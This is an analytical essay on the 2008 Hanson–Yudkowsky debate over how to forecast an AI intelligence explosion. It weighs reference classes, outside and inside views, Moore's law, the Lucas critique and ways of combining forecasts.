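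Yudkowsky replied that nothing in the past was similar enough to AI to support an outside view of when it would arrive. He thought an outside view needs cases that are almost "independent and identically distributed", meaning that they come from the same process and don't affect one another, like flips of one coin. He considered anything looser an analogy, and thought people tend to choose their analogies after deciding what the answer should be.

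Hanson pointed out that Kahneman and Lovallo had not asked for anything so strict. He even proposed a reference class for events that supposedly have none. One could collect past predictions of events said to be unlike anything before, then count how many came true and how long they took. That would give a useful estimate for AI, even to someone who knew nothing else about the subject.

Yudkowsky thought nobody could do this. He replied to Hanson that anyone who proposes such a class already has a good idea of what it will contain. He asked why one shouldn't use all predictions about technology instead, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had compiled the cases, he said, so forecasters would have to rely on memory, and would probably recall successes or failures depending on what they wanted to prove. He thought an outside view was possible when one could look up, or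 ask an expert, what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing. Choosing analogies to support an argument did not count, even if they were presented in statistical terms.

His example of a good reference class came from Kahneman, who helped to write a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making in the 1970s. Everyone on the team, including an expert on curricula, expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the others had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight more years to finish.

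Yudkowsky thought this worked because the class was obvious, but it was obvious only after Kahneman asked. The expert already knew the figures and had still made an optimistic estimate without thinking of them. Yudkowsky declined to list what makes a class obvious, because people would argue about each item in their own favour. Leaving the term undefined is reasonable for one person trying to be honest, but it doesn't help two people who find different classes obvious.

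Hanson answered with another passage from Kahneman and Lovallo, who warned that people treat important decisions as unique even when they have information about similar ones, and that ignoring what is special about a case can feel irresponsible. He said that one can analyze any set of cases statistically, and that inside views go wrong so often that even a rough comparison with other cases usually does much better. He compared this to the surprising success of simple formulas that add up a few weighted facts.

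The evidence for such formulas is good. In 2000 William Grove and his colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared formulas with expert judgement, mostly in medicine and psychology, and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. But researchers could test those formulas on many patients or students, and nobody can test a formula on many economic transitions.

Max More, another member of the list, joined Hanson's thread and mentioned a later article by Lovallo and Kahneman. In More's summary, the outside view is especially valuable for projects a company has never attempted, such as entering a new market. This counts against Yudkowsky's demand for nearly identical cases. But a market that is new to one company is usually familiar to others, whereas nobody had built a machine that could redesign itself.

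### Two self-evident classes

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 21 June 2008, the day after Hanson's post on growth modes. His dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* begins with an argument from Plato's *Phaedo*. Waking and sleep come from each other, the argument goes, and death comes from life, so life must also come from death and our souls must survive. Plato's opponent, Phaecrinon, objects that dying is different from falling asleep. Plato, who in Yudkowsky's version has read Kahneman, replies that the managers of late software projects always say their project is different.

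Phaecrinon says that Kahneman compared things almost as alike as flips of the same coin. Plato calls this another special excuse. That reply would rule out every objection to a comparison, since each one has to name a difference.

Phaecrinon then brings up the engineers who landed the first spacecraft on the Moon, with no earlier landings to average. Plato accepts this case because detailed calculations have often worked for engineers, so the outside view itself supports trusting them. This is a good answer, and Hanson would rely on much the same idea in November. Phaecrinon replies that Plato has now admitted his rule has limits. Someone who always finishes Christmas shopping a day early should not expect to finish a textbook a day before the deadline.

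Phaecrinon then raises the dialogue's main problem by asking why life should be like sleep and not like a candle, which burns down and does not light itself again the next day. Plato finds it self-evident that life belongs with cyclical processes, because people grow strong and then weaken, as the Sun does each day. Phaecrinon asks what two people can do if both claim to take the outside view but find different classes self-evident. They can't test which resemblance is more important, but if they argue about what happens inside the process, they can at least make predictions that someone might check.

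Yudkowsky later called this problem "reference class tennis". In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he gives the example of a reader who grouped the intelligence explosion with beliefs that a new world was coming, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson grouped it with economic transitions, which had happened several times.

Plato says at the end of the dialogue that causes may be easier to argue about, but that this does not make the conclusions more accurate. Two people might agree on something foolish when either of their conflicting outside views would have been more reliable. This is a serious objection to Yudkowsky's own method, and he writes no reply to it for Phaecrinon.

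One reader explained the difficulty with Bayes's theorem:

$$P(H \mid D, I) \;\propto\; P(H \mid I)\,P(D \mid H, I)$$

Here *H* is the prediction, *I* is the information that defines the class, and *D* is everything else known about the case. The outside view uses $P(H \mid I)$ as the answer and leaves out the last factor. The reader pointed out that moving facts between *D* and *I* can produce very different answers.

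Suppose that 30 of 100 past projects finished on time, including 12 of the 20 with an experienced manager. The estimated chance that a new project with an experienced manager will finish on time is then 30% if the class is all projects, or 60% if it is only those with experienced managers. A hundred projects are enough to check whether experience makes a difference, but Hanson had only four transitions, too few for any such check.

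Another reader suggested using the inside view to judge how powerful an AI could be and the outside view to judge how much progress a small team would make in building one. The outside view's answer seemed to be "very little". The suggestion is sensible and would have given each man part of what he wanted.

### Hanson's complaint about surface analogies

Hanson took the dialogue as an attack on his field. In the comments he asked whether any social scientists still read the blog, since Yudkowsky was implying that their analyses of social transitions were no more trustworthy than Plato's comparison of death to sleep. Yudkowsky said he wasn't dismissing economics and only doubted that economic trends would continue once minds ran on transistors. Hanson said that calling his concepts surface analogies was surely some kind of dismissal.

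Yudkowsky answered that "a deep principle times a surface analogy equals a surface analogy". He was alluding to the rule of probability that the chance of two claims both being true is never higher than the chance of the less likely one. For example, if a theory of growth is 95% likely to be right about human economies but only 30% likely to apply to machines, the chance of both is at most 30%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally to Yudkowsky, whose account of natural selection may be right about animals and still not apply to a machine that rewrites itself. A third reader was ruder to Hanson, comparing his forecast to predicting Miss World's shoe size from a decline over the last four winners, and added that Hanson had measured the feet of other people from each winner's country. The criticism is unfair when applied to his figures for farming and industry, but only slightly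 unfair for a series that starts with the brains of fossil animals.

The next day, Yudkowsky wrote a post explaining his distrust of arguments from resemblance. He argued that a computer chip adds numbers because its designers can prove that the transistors carry out addition, and that it would work just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus. If the chip gives a wrong sum, the designers can look for the faulty step, but a failed argument from resemblance has no such step, because the mistake was to trust the resemblance. He thought such arguments fail when the cases have different underlying causes, especially if someone has even a slight motive for choosing one class of cases over another.

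Hanson replied that a resemblance can look superficial to one person and causal to another who knows the relevant concepts. He said he had first listed the pattern of past transitions and then tried to explain it by deeper causes. He did offer such an explanation for why first movers had gained less each time, but he said much less about why growth should speed up by a similar factor at each transition. His projected doubling time depended on that similarity.

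Yudkowsky also compared building neural networks to voodoo in this post. Neural networks are the most successful approach to AI so far, and a rule against trusting a resemblance until someone understands the mechanism would have ruled them out.

### Moore's law and the weak inside view

Yudkowsky turned his doubts into a method in "The Weak Inside View", a post of 18 November reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky. He divided problems into three kinds to explain why he avoided numerical forecasts.

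| Problem | What to use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People understand each part precisely | Strong inside view: calculate the result | The path of the first Moon rocket |
| Many past cases have similar causes, and people are usually too optimistic | Outside view: expect similar results | Writing a textbook |
| The underlying causes have changed | Weak inside view: draw only loose conclusions, where the support is lopsided | Self-improving AI |

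Yudkowsky's test for whether the underlying causes had changed came from Moore's law, the observation that the computing power of chips doubles roughly every 18 months to two years. He had once used the law to estimate when hardware would match the brain, but later decided that such dates were worthless because a better-designed mind might need much less hardware.

Yudkowsky was willing to extend Moore's law from 2008 to 2015, since similar people would be designing the chips. He objected to forecasters who extended it past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a brain, because by then machines would be doing the engineers' work. Progress had depended partly on the speed of human thought, so he thought nobody should extend the old rate past that change without explaining what had produced the rate. He expected progress to speed up if engineers thought a million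 times as fast, but he would not say by how much.

A reader disagreed, arguing that chip designers already used more computing power in each generation just to keep the doubling time from getting longer, because they had solved the easier problems first. The reader thought the graph would get less reliable further into the future, but that no other method would ever become more reliable than the graph. The reader added that companies that had bet against the graph had done badly.

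Yudkowsky worked out what this implied. In ten years, minds a million times as fast as ours would do ten million years of thinking, but under Moore's law their chips would become only a hundred times as fast. The reader was not persuaded, and Yudkowsky said he had no idea how to take the argument further. Both had looked at the causes this time, so discussing causes did not guarantee the progress Phaecrinon had hoped for.

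Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the effect, since it would be strange if a millionfold increase in the speed of research made no difference to its results. The reader was right that the difficulty of the remaining problems also matters, because it determines whether the speed-up is large enough for a foom. Evidence that gives "lopsided support" to some acceleration therefore gives much weaker support to an explosion.

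His rule also counts more strongly against using Moore's law than against using Hanson's growth modes. Moore's law covers a period in which people designed every chip, while Hanson's series spans changes in what produced growth, from hunting to farming to factories. If the speed-ups were of similar size, the pattern had held through two such changes and might hold through another. But people with the same kind of brain ran both the farms and the factories. The first humans are the only example of a new kind of mind, and for them Hanson had to compare the growth of brains with the growth of a population.

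Yudkowsky wondered how the weak inside view had done in the past when it conflicted with a trend, and couldn't think of any cases. The physicist Leo Szilard may be one. In 1933 he worked out that neutrons might start a chain reaction, when nothing in the history of explosives suggested a bomb thousands of times as powerful as any before it. But Szilard comes to mind because he was right, and Yudkowsky had warned Hanson in 2005 about collecting cases this way. A proper test would have to include all the people who reasoned carefully about causes and were wrong.

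### Hammers and hemlock

Hanson disliked the choice between surface analogies and inside views. On 19 November, in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he proposed that they talk instead about abstractions, descriptions that leave out some details to emphasize others. His example was a hammer. Someone working out how hard it hits needs to know its length and the weight of its head. Someone deciding whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm needs to know that it is long and conducts electricity. Its colour doesn't matter for either question, but it is important to someone who wants to hang the hammer on a wall.

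Similarity depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hammer and a mask with matching colours are similar as decorations, but their colours don't indicate how heavy they are to carry. Hanson concluded that no feature is deep or superficial in itself. He thought the useful abstractions for the creation of machine minds came from research on innovation and economic growth, under which the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were similar in the ways that mattered.

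Yudkowsky commented that even the origin of life consisted of ordinary atoms. No earlier event resembled it as a whole, but someone who knew how the parts behaved might have foreseen what a new arrangement of them would do. Hanson asked whether he had completely failed to communicate, since he had just listed many ways to reason about a hammer and Yudkowsky had gone back to a choice between analogy and causal modelling.

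Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?*. He described an abstraction as a boundary that someone proposes to draw around things in order to make predictions about them as a group, so the important question was where the boundary came from. He gave two ways to predict that hemlock will kill Socrates. One is to note that Socrates is human and that hemlock has killed other humans. The other is to work out how the poison affects the connection between nerves and muscles, and this could work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock.

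Yudkowsky also found a gap in Hanson's hammer list. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry in a toolkit depends on its volume and mass. A pin three metres long has very little of either but would be very awkward to pack. People who hear this example immediately add shape to the list because they imagine packing the pin. Yudkowsky argued that Hanson had been using this kind of causal reasoning all along to choose his abstractions. In his view, Hanson was already taking an inside view when he put farming and industry in a class with AI, even if he took an outside view of the class afterwards.

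This is why Yudkowsky objected to Hanson calling them all "singularities", a word that makes it seem natural to expect the next one to be like the others. But a reader observed that Yudkowsky's own term, "optimization process", was just as broad. It covers natural selection, human thought and AI, and makes it seem natural to rank them by how well they search.

Hanson defended his class by describing Yudkowsky's scenario in economic terms. In his description, an AI's overall ability, which depends mainly on what it knows, suddenly grows faster because it has a new way to feed its growth back into itself. He said that economists already had well-tested concepts for such systems. The class was therefore more than a shared label, because it included the feedback that Yudkowsky cared about, though Hanson did not specify here how strong that feedback is.

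Both ways of predicting Socrates' death also rely on past cases, either of whole events or of their parts. The chemist's prediction relies on having seen many organic molecules, just as Plato said that engineers expect each screw to behave as it always has. Yudkowsky's method therefore needs well-understood parts, and in 2008 nobody understood the parts of intelligence nearly as well as chemists understood molecules.

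### A record of use or a causal account

In early December, Hanson turned his preference for tested concepts into a general rule. "Test Near, Apply Far" argues that new theories are far too easy to invent, so people should first test them on subjects they know a lot about. For distant subjects, they should use only ideas that have already worked elsewhere. For example, someone who doubts that betting markets can forecast the distant future should try them on questions that will soon have answers, and someone who proposes a new kind of matter to fill the empty regions of the universe should look for it nearby.

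Yudkowsky applied the rule to the origin of human intelligence, asking which concepts an observer could have tested before humans existed and then used to predict them. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. This is awkward for him because the arrival of machine minds might be another such case. It doesn't follow that an observer with untested concepts would have done better.

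*Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) contrasts Hanson's rule with the weak inside view as two approaches to difficult forecasts. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the two men's smaller predictions with later events and concludes that Hanson's rule looks like a pretty good policy.

Yudkowsky's main objection, in "Underconstrained Abstractions", was that several different theories can fit the same past. One model of economic growth assumes that people get new ideas by combining old ones. If they combine them three at a time, *N* ideas allow

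$$\frac{N!}{3!\,(N-3)!}$$

combinations, which is 161,700 for 100 ideas. The model then uses only the fact that this is more than anyone can explore. Good agreement with growth data would therefore support only the claim that ideas outnumber the people available to explore them. It would provide no evidence that people invent things by combining ideas in threes.

Moore's law has the same problem. It might describe progress per year, per dollar invested, or per hour of thought by researchers. All three can fit the record up to 2008. But if researchers thought 100 times as fast, and nothing else held them back, chips would still double every 18 months under the first version, and every five and a half days under the last.

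Even a well-tested trend can mislead someone who applies it badly. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used Moore's law to forecast how powerful supercomputers would be in 2008, and if anything he underestimated them. He also expected computers that powerful to bring human-level AI, but he spent much less time defending that step, and the AI did not arrive.

Each man's standard favours his own list of precedents. Hanson wanted concepts with a long record of use. The concepts of growth economics had such a record, so farming and industry qualified as precedents, but Yudkowsky's ideas about optimization did not have one. Yudkowsky wanted an account of what causes change, and in his, the most important causes were changes to the process that finds designs. By that standard, the first replicator and the human brain matter most, and farming hardly matters.

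Neither man fully met his own standard. Thousands of economists had tested theories of growth, but they had not tested the practice of dividing today's doubling time by the size of earlier speed-ups, which Hanson had worked out himself in an unpublished manuscript. Yudkowsky's causal account had no measured quantities, and he himself judged whether the support for it was lopsided. By then, people were using "outside view" and "inside view" in senses far from Kahneman's curriculum example. *Inside vs. outside view* notes that Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 that everyone avoid both terms.

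Hanson did not always use the same reference class either. On 4 December he compared Yudkowsky's claim that AI would either stall or explode to a company's business plan. The company studies many models of demand, finds that nearly all of them predict very slow or very fast growth, and asks for a million dollars because it could earn billions if the fast models are right. Hanson argued that investors should be sceptical because very few such investments earn billions, however many models predict that they could.

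This is a good criticism of treating a count of models as a probability. But a sceptical investor would have been just as wary of Hanson's own forecast of an economy that doubles every month, which he thought the three past jumps in growth justified. Explosive growth looks very unlikely when classed with ambitious business plans and overdue when classed with economic transitions, and Hanson used each class where it supported him.

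Yudkowsky pressed Hanson to say what counted as a tested concept. He asked whether chips would have improved at the same rate as before if computers had been able to run human-level researchers in 1970, and whether hundreds of researchers had tested the theory behind the answer. Hanson mentioned his paper on growth with machine intelligence, which he called an early and crude attempt and which used one of the simplest standard models. Yudkowsky read it and objected that it made workers cheaper but never faster than humans. He asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add to a standard model before it became untested too. Hanson explained his modelling choices but gave no number or rule.

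They made more progress when they discussed the model itself. Hanson said that economists usually start with a single quantity of labour, combining the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. Yudkowsky answered that nine women cannot have a baby in one month. If computers became 100 times as fast, their owner could run 100 times as many researchers, the same researchers 100 times as fast, or some mixture, and would choose whichever gave the most progress. The gain should therefore be at least as large as the gain from speed alone. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat researchers' speed and number separately.

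## Whether there was a way to choose between the reference classes

Hanson and Yudkowsky faced an old problem in the philosophy of probability. In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, the English logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. In his example, John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Both figures can be correct, but neither is enough to decide whether Smith should go, because he belongs to both groups and to countless others.

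Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis. Reichenbach thought that if nobody had counted them, nothing followed from the two wider classes, and the only remedy was to find out more about the people who belong to both.

The arrival of humans is the only clear case on both Hanson's list and Yudkowsky's. It sped up growth and also changed how good designs are found, but one case is too few for statistics. The class of machines that redesign themselves is narrower still, and in 2008 its most advanced member was EURISKO. As a class gets narrower, its members become more like the new case, but there are fewer of them. Reichenbach's advice works only if a class that is narrow enough to be relevant still has enough members for statistics.

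The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that defining probability as something other than a frequency doesn't avoid the reference class problem. He answers that probabilities are always relative to a condition. The chance that one group pulls far ahead given an economic transition can differ, without contradiction, from the chance given a new way of finding designs. That removes the paradox, but someone preparing for AI still needs to know which figure to act on.

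### When past cases support a forecast

In 2005 Yudkowsky had asked for past cases that were almost independent and identically distributed. Statisticians can manage with a weaker condition called exchangeability, which the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti studied in the 1930s. Outcomes are exchangeable for someone whose probability for a whole series doesn't depend on its order:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n) = P(x_{\pi(1)}, x_{\pi(2)}, \dots, x_{\pi(n)}) \quad \text{for every reordering } \pi$$

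Suppose someone draws balls from a barrel, putting each one back, without knowing how many are red. Each red ball is a reason to expect more red ones, so the draws are not independent for this person. But their order doesn't affect their probability, so red, red, white is as probable as white, red, red. De Finetti proved that anyone who treats the order of an endless series as irrelevant in this way must reason as if the barrel held some fixed but unknown proportion of red balls. Past draws are evidence about that proportion, and so about the next draw, as long as it comes from the same barrel.

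Yudkowsky used the same picture, without the technical term, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He imagined a student who plans to finish an assignment eight days early. The student had similar plans for the last three assignments but finished each only a day or two early. The student insists that this time is different, and Yudkowsky suggests offering a bet. He thought a forecast based on the past assignments was sound because the new one differed from them no more than they differed from one another.

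Hanson's list does better by this standard than Yudkowsky allowed. Animal brains, foragers, farms and factories differ so much that AI may not differ from them much more than they differ from one another. However, such a mixed class would normally give scattered results. If the speed-ups were of similar size, the reason might be a deep regularity, or luck and the choice of figures, and three cases are too few to tell which.

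Hanson also took the order of the past cases into account for one forecast but not for another. To forecast the new doubling time, he gave each past speed-up equal weight, regardless of when it happened. To forecast who would benefit, he relied on a trend in which first movers had gained less each time. He may have been right to do both, since the speed of growth and the advantage to first movers are different things, but then he needed a reason why one followed a trend and the other didn't.

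Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much a few cases can show. If every possible frequency is equally likely beforehand, and something has happened in *s* of *n* exchangeable cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. Life and humans each left all rivals far behind, while the gains from farming and industry spread more widely, so the chance of another single winner depends on which of these events one counts.

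| Cases counted | Single winners | Chance next time |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, industry | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| Humans, farming, industry | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| Life, humans, farming, industry | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Life, humans | 2 of 2 | 75% |

With so few cases, the results depend heavily on the rule's starting assumption, so nobody should take them as forecasts. They show how much the answer changes when only the boundary of the class changes. Hanson could not have got his figure of under 1% by counting, because that would have required about a hundred past transitions, all with shared gains. Yudkowsky's figure of more than 70% happens to be close to the one in the last row, but he would have rejected the calculation.

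### When the cause of a pattern changes

Economists had a version of this argument in the 1970s. In data from earlier decades, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. This suggested that governments could get more jobs by accepting some inflation. But in 1975 the United States had inflation of about 9% and unemployment of about 8.5%.

Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why such bargains fail. If prices usually rise by 2% a year and suddenly rise by 5%, many firms will think demand for their own product has grown, and hire more people. Once everyone expects 5%, workers ask for higher wages and the extra jobs disappear. The old relationship between inflation and employment held while the central bank was trying to restrain inflation, and shifted when the bank stopped. This is the Lucas critique, that a statistical pattern can break when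 something changes the behaviour that produced it. Lucas wanted economists to model that behaviour directly, an approach they call microfoundations.

In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky applied the critique to growth curves. He recalled asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil why Moore's law should continue at the same pace once machines were far more powerful than brains. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the law going. He also seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow as fast as the machines' ability to improve them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two should cancel out so neatly. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he thought it physically possible for a mind to experience as much time as passed between Socrates and Alan Turing in about 21 hours. He didn't believe such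 a mind would still need 18 months to design the next chip.

Yudkowsky said it would be unfair to treat Kurzweil as a stand-in for Hanson, but felt that he and Hanson had been stuck on something similar. He now complained that Hanson's growth model left out faster, larger and better-designed minds. He expected all three to help more than extra workers did, and better design to help most, so he concluded that Hanson's estimates would be much too low. Hanson read a draft and replied that modellers usually have to leave factors out, and that doing so does not mean they think those factors are negligible. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that everything left out here pointed in the same direction.

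The best defence of Hanson is that his forecast already allows for a break, since it uses earlier breaks in growth to guess the size of the next one. The Lucas critique counts against this only if the sizes of the breaks also depend on something that is about to change. They may well, but that needs a separate argument.

Another defence is that causal models often forecast worse than crude rules do, even when the causes are real. In 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested several leading theories of exchange rates against the assumption that rates would not change. The theories did no better over periods of up to a year, even when Meese and Rogoff supplied the true future values of the variables that were supposed to move the rates. In Yudkowsky's paper, an imaginary critic complains that nobody has measured the "difficulty" of designing chips, and that other invented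 curves might give entirely different answers. Yudkowsky accepted that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. Lucas's remedy works best where economists can observe the underlying behaviour, and in 2013 nobody could observe what happens when a mind redesigns itself.

The speed of individual computer processors is a good test of both approaches, because the trend did break. Speeds had risen for decades across several kinds of hardware, then stalled in about 2004, when chips began to leak too much current and produce too much heat. *Model Combination and Adjustment* counts this as a success for the inside view. A reader asked whether anyone had predicted it, and a researcher later went through the semiconductor industry's published roadmaps. He found that the industry had identified the main obstacles in advance and warned that progress might stall between 2003 and 2005, but he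 found nobody who had said that it would. The roadmaps' targets for chip speed also stayed far too high until the 2007 edition.

So people who understood the causes knew roughly where the danger lay, but most of them kept extending the trend. The case supports Yudkowsky's claim that causes can warn of a break. But this break was downward, and he was confident that Moore's law would break upward. The Lucas critique doesn't by itself imply a direction, so his confidence had to come from his view that faster engineers would more than make up for the growing difficulty of the work.

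In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky also suggested how the two sides might make progress. He listed many processes that turn thought or effort into results, among them chess programs, chip manufacture, human evolution and scientific publishing, whose growth curves have different shapes. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, for example, but he doubted that the world had changed more from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970. He thought it a mistake to pick a favourite curve and declare that AI would follow it, because all the curves are real and a good theory should fit every one of them. He suggested that each side could write down its assumptions about returns to intelligence and say which of them the historical record rules out.

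This is a much better test than asking which event AI most resembles, but it would have taken time, and several theories might have passed it. Recent estimates of how strongly software research feeds back on itself are a first step in the same direction, but their range is still consistent with both a stall and an explosion.

### The sequel of 2010

In January 2010, just over a year after the debate, a user called taw restarted the argument on LessWrong, the forum that had grown out of Overcoming Bias. In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, taw put the singularity in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, and cryonics (freezing people who have died in the hope that doctors will one day revive them) in the class of things that promise eternal life. Taw gave both classes a success rate of 0%. Taw invited readers to find a convincing class in which either the singularity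 or cryonics did well, but doubted that they could.

Readers took less than a page to propose other reference classes. One put cryonics with technologies that let people recover from what was once irreversible death, such as heart transplants and resuscitation, but then objected that these all involve the heart, which is basically a pump, while cryonics depends on the brain. Another reader mentioned people who had survived for up to an hour without air in icy water. Yudkowsky assigned taw's scepticism to "beliefs the future will be just like the past", gave that class a success rate of zero as well, and wrote "PONG".

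Yudkowsky also said that taw's rule amounted to expecting that nothing ever happens for the first time, and asked what it would have implied about the Wright brothers. A reader answered that the same rule correctly predicts that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine. The reply is fair, but it helps Yudkowsky more than taw, because aeroplanes and perpetual motion machines had the same record in 1900: nobody had built a working one of either. People could tell them apart by facts about how they work, since birds fly and physics forbids perpetual motion.

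Taw's side had good examples too. One reader noted that people had repeatedly expected coal or food to run out and end economic growth, and that anyone who ignored the details and looked at other periods since 1800 would have expected growth to continue, as it did. Yudkowsky accepted these as successes but thought the reader might have picked them selectively, and he offered nuclear weapons, the Moon landing and the internet as counterexamples. The reader replied that none of those had changed the long-run growth trend. By then they disagreed about what to forecast, and more examples couldn't settle that.

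An exchange in the same thread shows how hard it is to check such claims. Taw said that nobody had predicted the fall of the Soviet Union. Another reader recalled that everyone he knew in intelligence work had expected it by the late 1980s, and Hanson asked whether anybody had documented that record. The reader asked around and found plenty of anecdotes but only two firm predictions, one of them made more or less after the event.

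In his longer answer, the post about the student, Yudkowsky argued that the right reference class becomes obvious only when it is too late to be useful, an objection that applies to Hanson as much as to taw. If a local takeoff happens, everyone will say that it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say that it resembled farming, and if nothing happens, that it resembled the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. Yudkowsky said that he could pick a class too, but preferred not to. He could group AI with life and human design as huge changes in how optimization works, and the lesson of that class would be that people who expect business as usual end up looking far too cautious.

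Yudkowsky mainly objected that people used the words "outside view" to end an argument. In a June 2008 post, Hanson had warned readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception. Yudkowsky thought this implied that they should accept the growth forecast and stop there. The only evidence for stopping came from studies of tasks like homework and Christmas shopping, and he could not see how those studies showed that arguments about the internal workings of a self-improving AI were irrelevant.

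Hanson replied in the comments that this was unfair. He said he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, had continued long after that one post, and had offered much more than a projection from the last three jumps. He now described inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. Outside views use concepts close to the surface of things, whose value many people already know, while inside views use more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. He said his objection had been that Yudkowsky's concepts were not well enough grounded, and that raising it did not end the conversation.

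The record supports Hanson, who had argued for weeks about Engelbart, emulation, cities and leaks. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to halt discussion, but maintained that he had in the June post. Another reader distinguished refusing to hear an argument from predicting that arguments of a certain kind will turn out to be weak, and Hanson did the latter in the June post.

Yudkowsky proposed listing the underlying events as plain facts, without labels such as "transition", and seeing how much they implied about AI. He thought farming would then look like very weak evidence. But his own examples, described the same way, would be a molecule that copied itself and an ape that talked, and these might look weak too. Hanson proposed comparing the concepts, including how ambiguous they were and how useful they had been to other people.

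They also found a case where Hanson's choice of reference class looked selective. Hanson thought the history of contact between peoples was the obvious guide to meeting aliens. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson did not instead extend the trend towards more peaceful contact as technology improved, since he used similar reasoning to argue that AIs would trade with humans. Yudkowsky suspected that in such cases people search for a class that fits a conclusion they already hold.

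### Several classes at once

In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, proposed that forecasters use several reference classes rather than look for the one right class. They would weight each class by its relevance, then adjust the result using what they know about the case itself. To choose a restaurant in an unfamiliar city, for example, he would combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and his own liking for Asian food. If he then ate a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, he would change his plans regardless of the reviews.

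This is sound advice for restaurants. For machine intelligence, suppose someone thinks the chance of a single winner is 2% if economic transitions are the right guide, and 80% if changes in optimization are. With a weight of *w* on the economic class, the combined forecast is

$$P = 0.02\,w + 0.8\,(1-w)$$

A weight of 90% on the economic class gives about 10%, an even split gives 41%, and a weight of 10% gives 72%. The higher figure largely determines the result unless its weight is tiny. If the economic class implied 0.2% instead of 2%, the first result would fall only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Even if the economic class implied no risk, the overall figure would be below 1% only if Yudkowsky's class had a weight under 1.25%. Anyone who shared Hanson's confidence would therefore have to believe both that economic transitions almost never have a single winner and that life and human minds were almost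 certainly the wrong comparison.

For restaurants or elections, the weights can come from experience. A diner who has followed the friend's advice 20 times knows how good it is. In general, evidence *D* changes the ratio of two weights by the ratio of the probabilities that each class gave to that evidence:

$$\frac{w_1'}{w_2'} = \frac{w_1}{w_2} \times \frac{P(D \mid 1)}{P(D \mid 2)}$$

In 2008, Hanson's and Yudkowsky's rules both fitted the known transitions, partly because the two men had drawn up the rules with those transitions in view. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to one, and each man kept the weights he started with.

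New evidence can help if it is more likely under one class than the other. Suppose someone begins with an even split and decides that the short leads of today's AI companies are three times as likely if economic transitions are the better guide. The weight on economic transitions rises to 75%, and the forecast falls from 41% to about 22%. But that factor of three depends on whether a company whose AI did its own research would also have a short lead. Judging that requires an idea of how such an AI would work, so the weights still depend on an inside view.

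Muehlhauser's proposal is still an improvement, because it makes people state a weight that others can question and makes it harder to ignore an awkward precedent altogether. A commenter pointed out that the standard Bayesian method of averaging models assumes that exactly one of them is correct and gradually puts all the weight on it, and that researchers have had better results with a method that allows a mixture to be correct. Allowing a mixture seems right for this debate, since whether an advantage spreads may depend both on what kind of thing has improved and on how much rivals can learn from one another.

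Muehlhauser also suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others. Kokotajlo went further in 2021 and asked people to drop the phrase. He had heard them use it for extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several guesses, correcting for bias and dismissing ideas that sounded weird. He estimated that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He thought people were giving these other methods credit for the success of reference classes in experiments, and wanted them to name the method they were using.

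Yudkowsky predicted that people would start calling all of it "reference class forecasting" instead. He proposed that the method is analogy if a new case is less like the members of a class than they are like one another. Another reader preferred Muehlhauser's smaller change because, in his experience, people usually made clear which outside view they meant.

Kokotajlo's proposal would have helped in 2008. Hanson would have had to say that he was extrapolating a trend in growth rates, and Yudkowsky that he was drawing an analogy with the origin of life and reasoning about the effects of self-improvement. Readers could then have judged each method on its own record, without carrying over results from studies about theses. The two men would still have disagreed about AI, because neither had based his opinion on the term "outside view".

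### Why they did not simply agree

The disagreement is also puzzling because both men thought that honest reasoners should not end up like this. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior probabilities must assign the same probability to an event if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Having the same priors means that they would believe the same things given the same information. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

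An opinion is itself evidence. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) call it a powerful summary of what a person knows, in a passage reproduced by Econlib. They argued that people who disagree persistently are usually not being honest with themselves about how much better informed they are than others. They thank Yudkowsky in the acknowledgements.

Yudkowsky gave an example of how this works in December 2008. Someone has evidence that a fair coin came up heads, and announces a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A second person hears this and answers 25%, or 1 to 3. If the second person is rational and took the announcement at face value, they must have had separate evidence favoring tails by 12 to 1, which turns odds of 4 to 1 for heads into 1 to 3. The first person should then accept 25%, even without learning what that evidence was.

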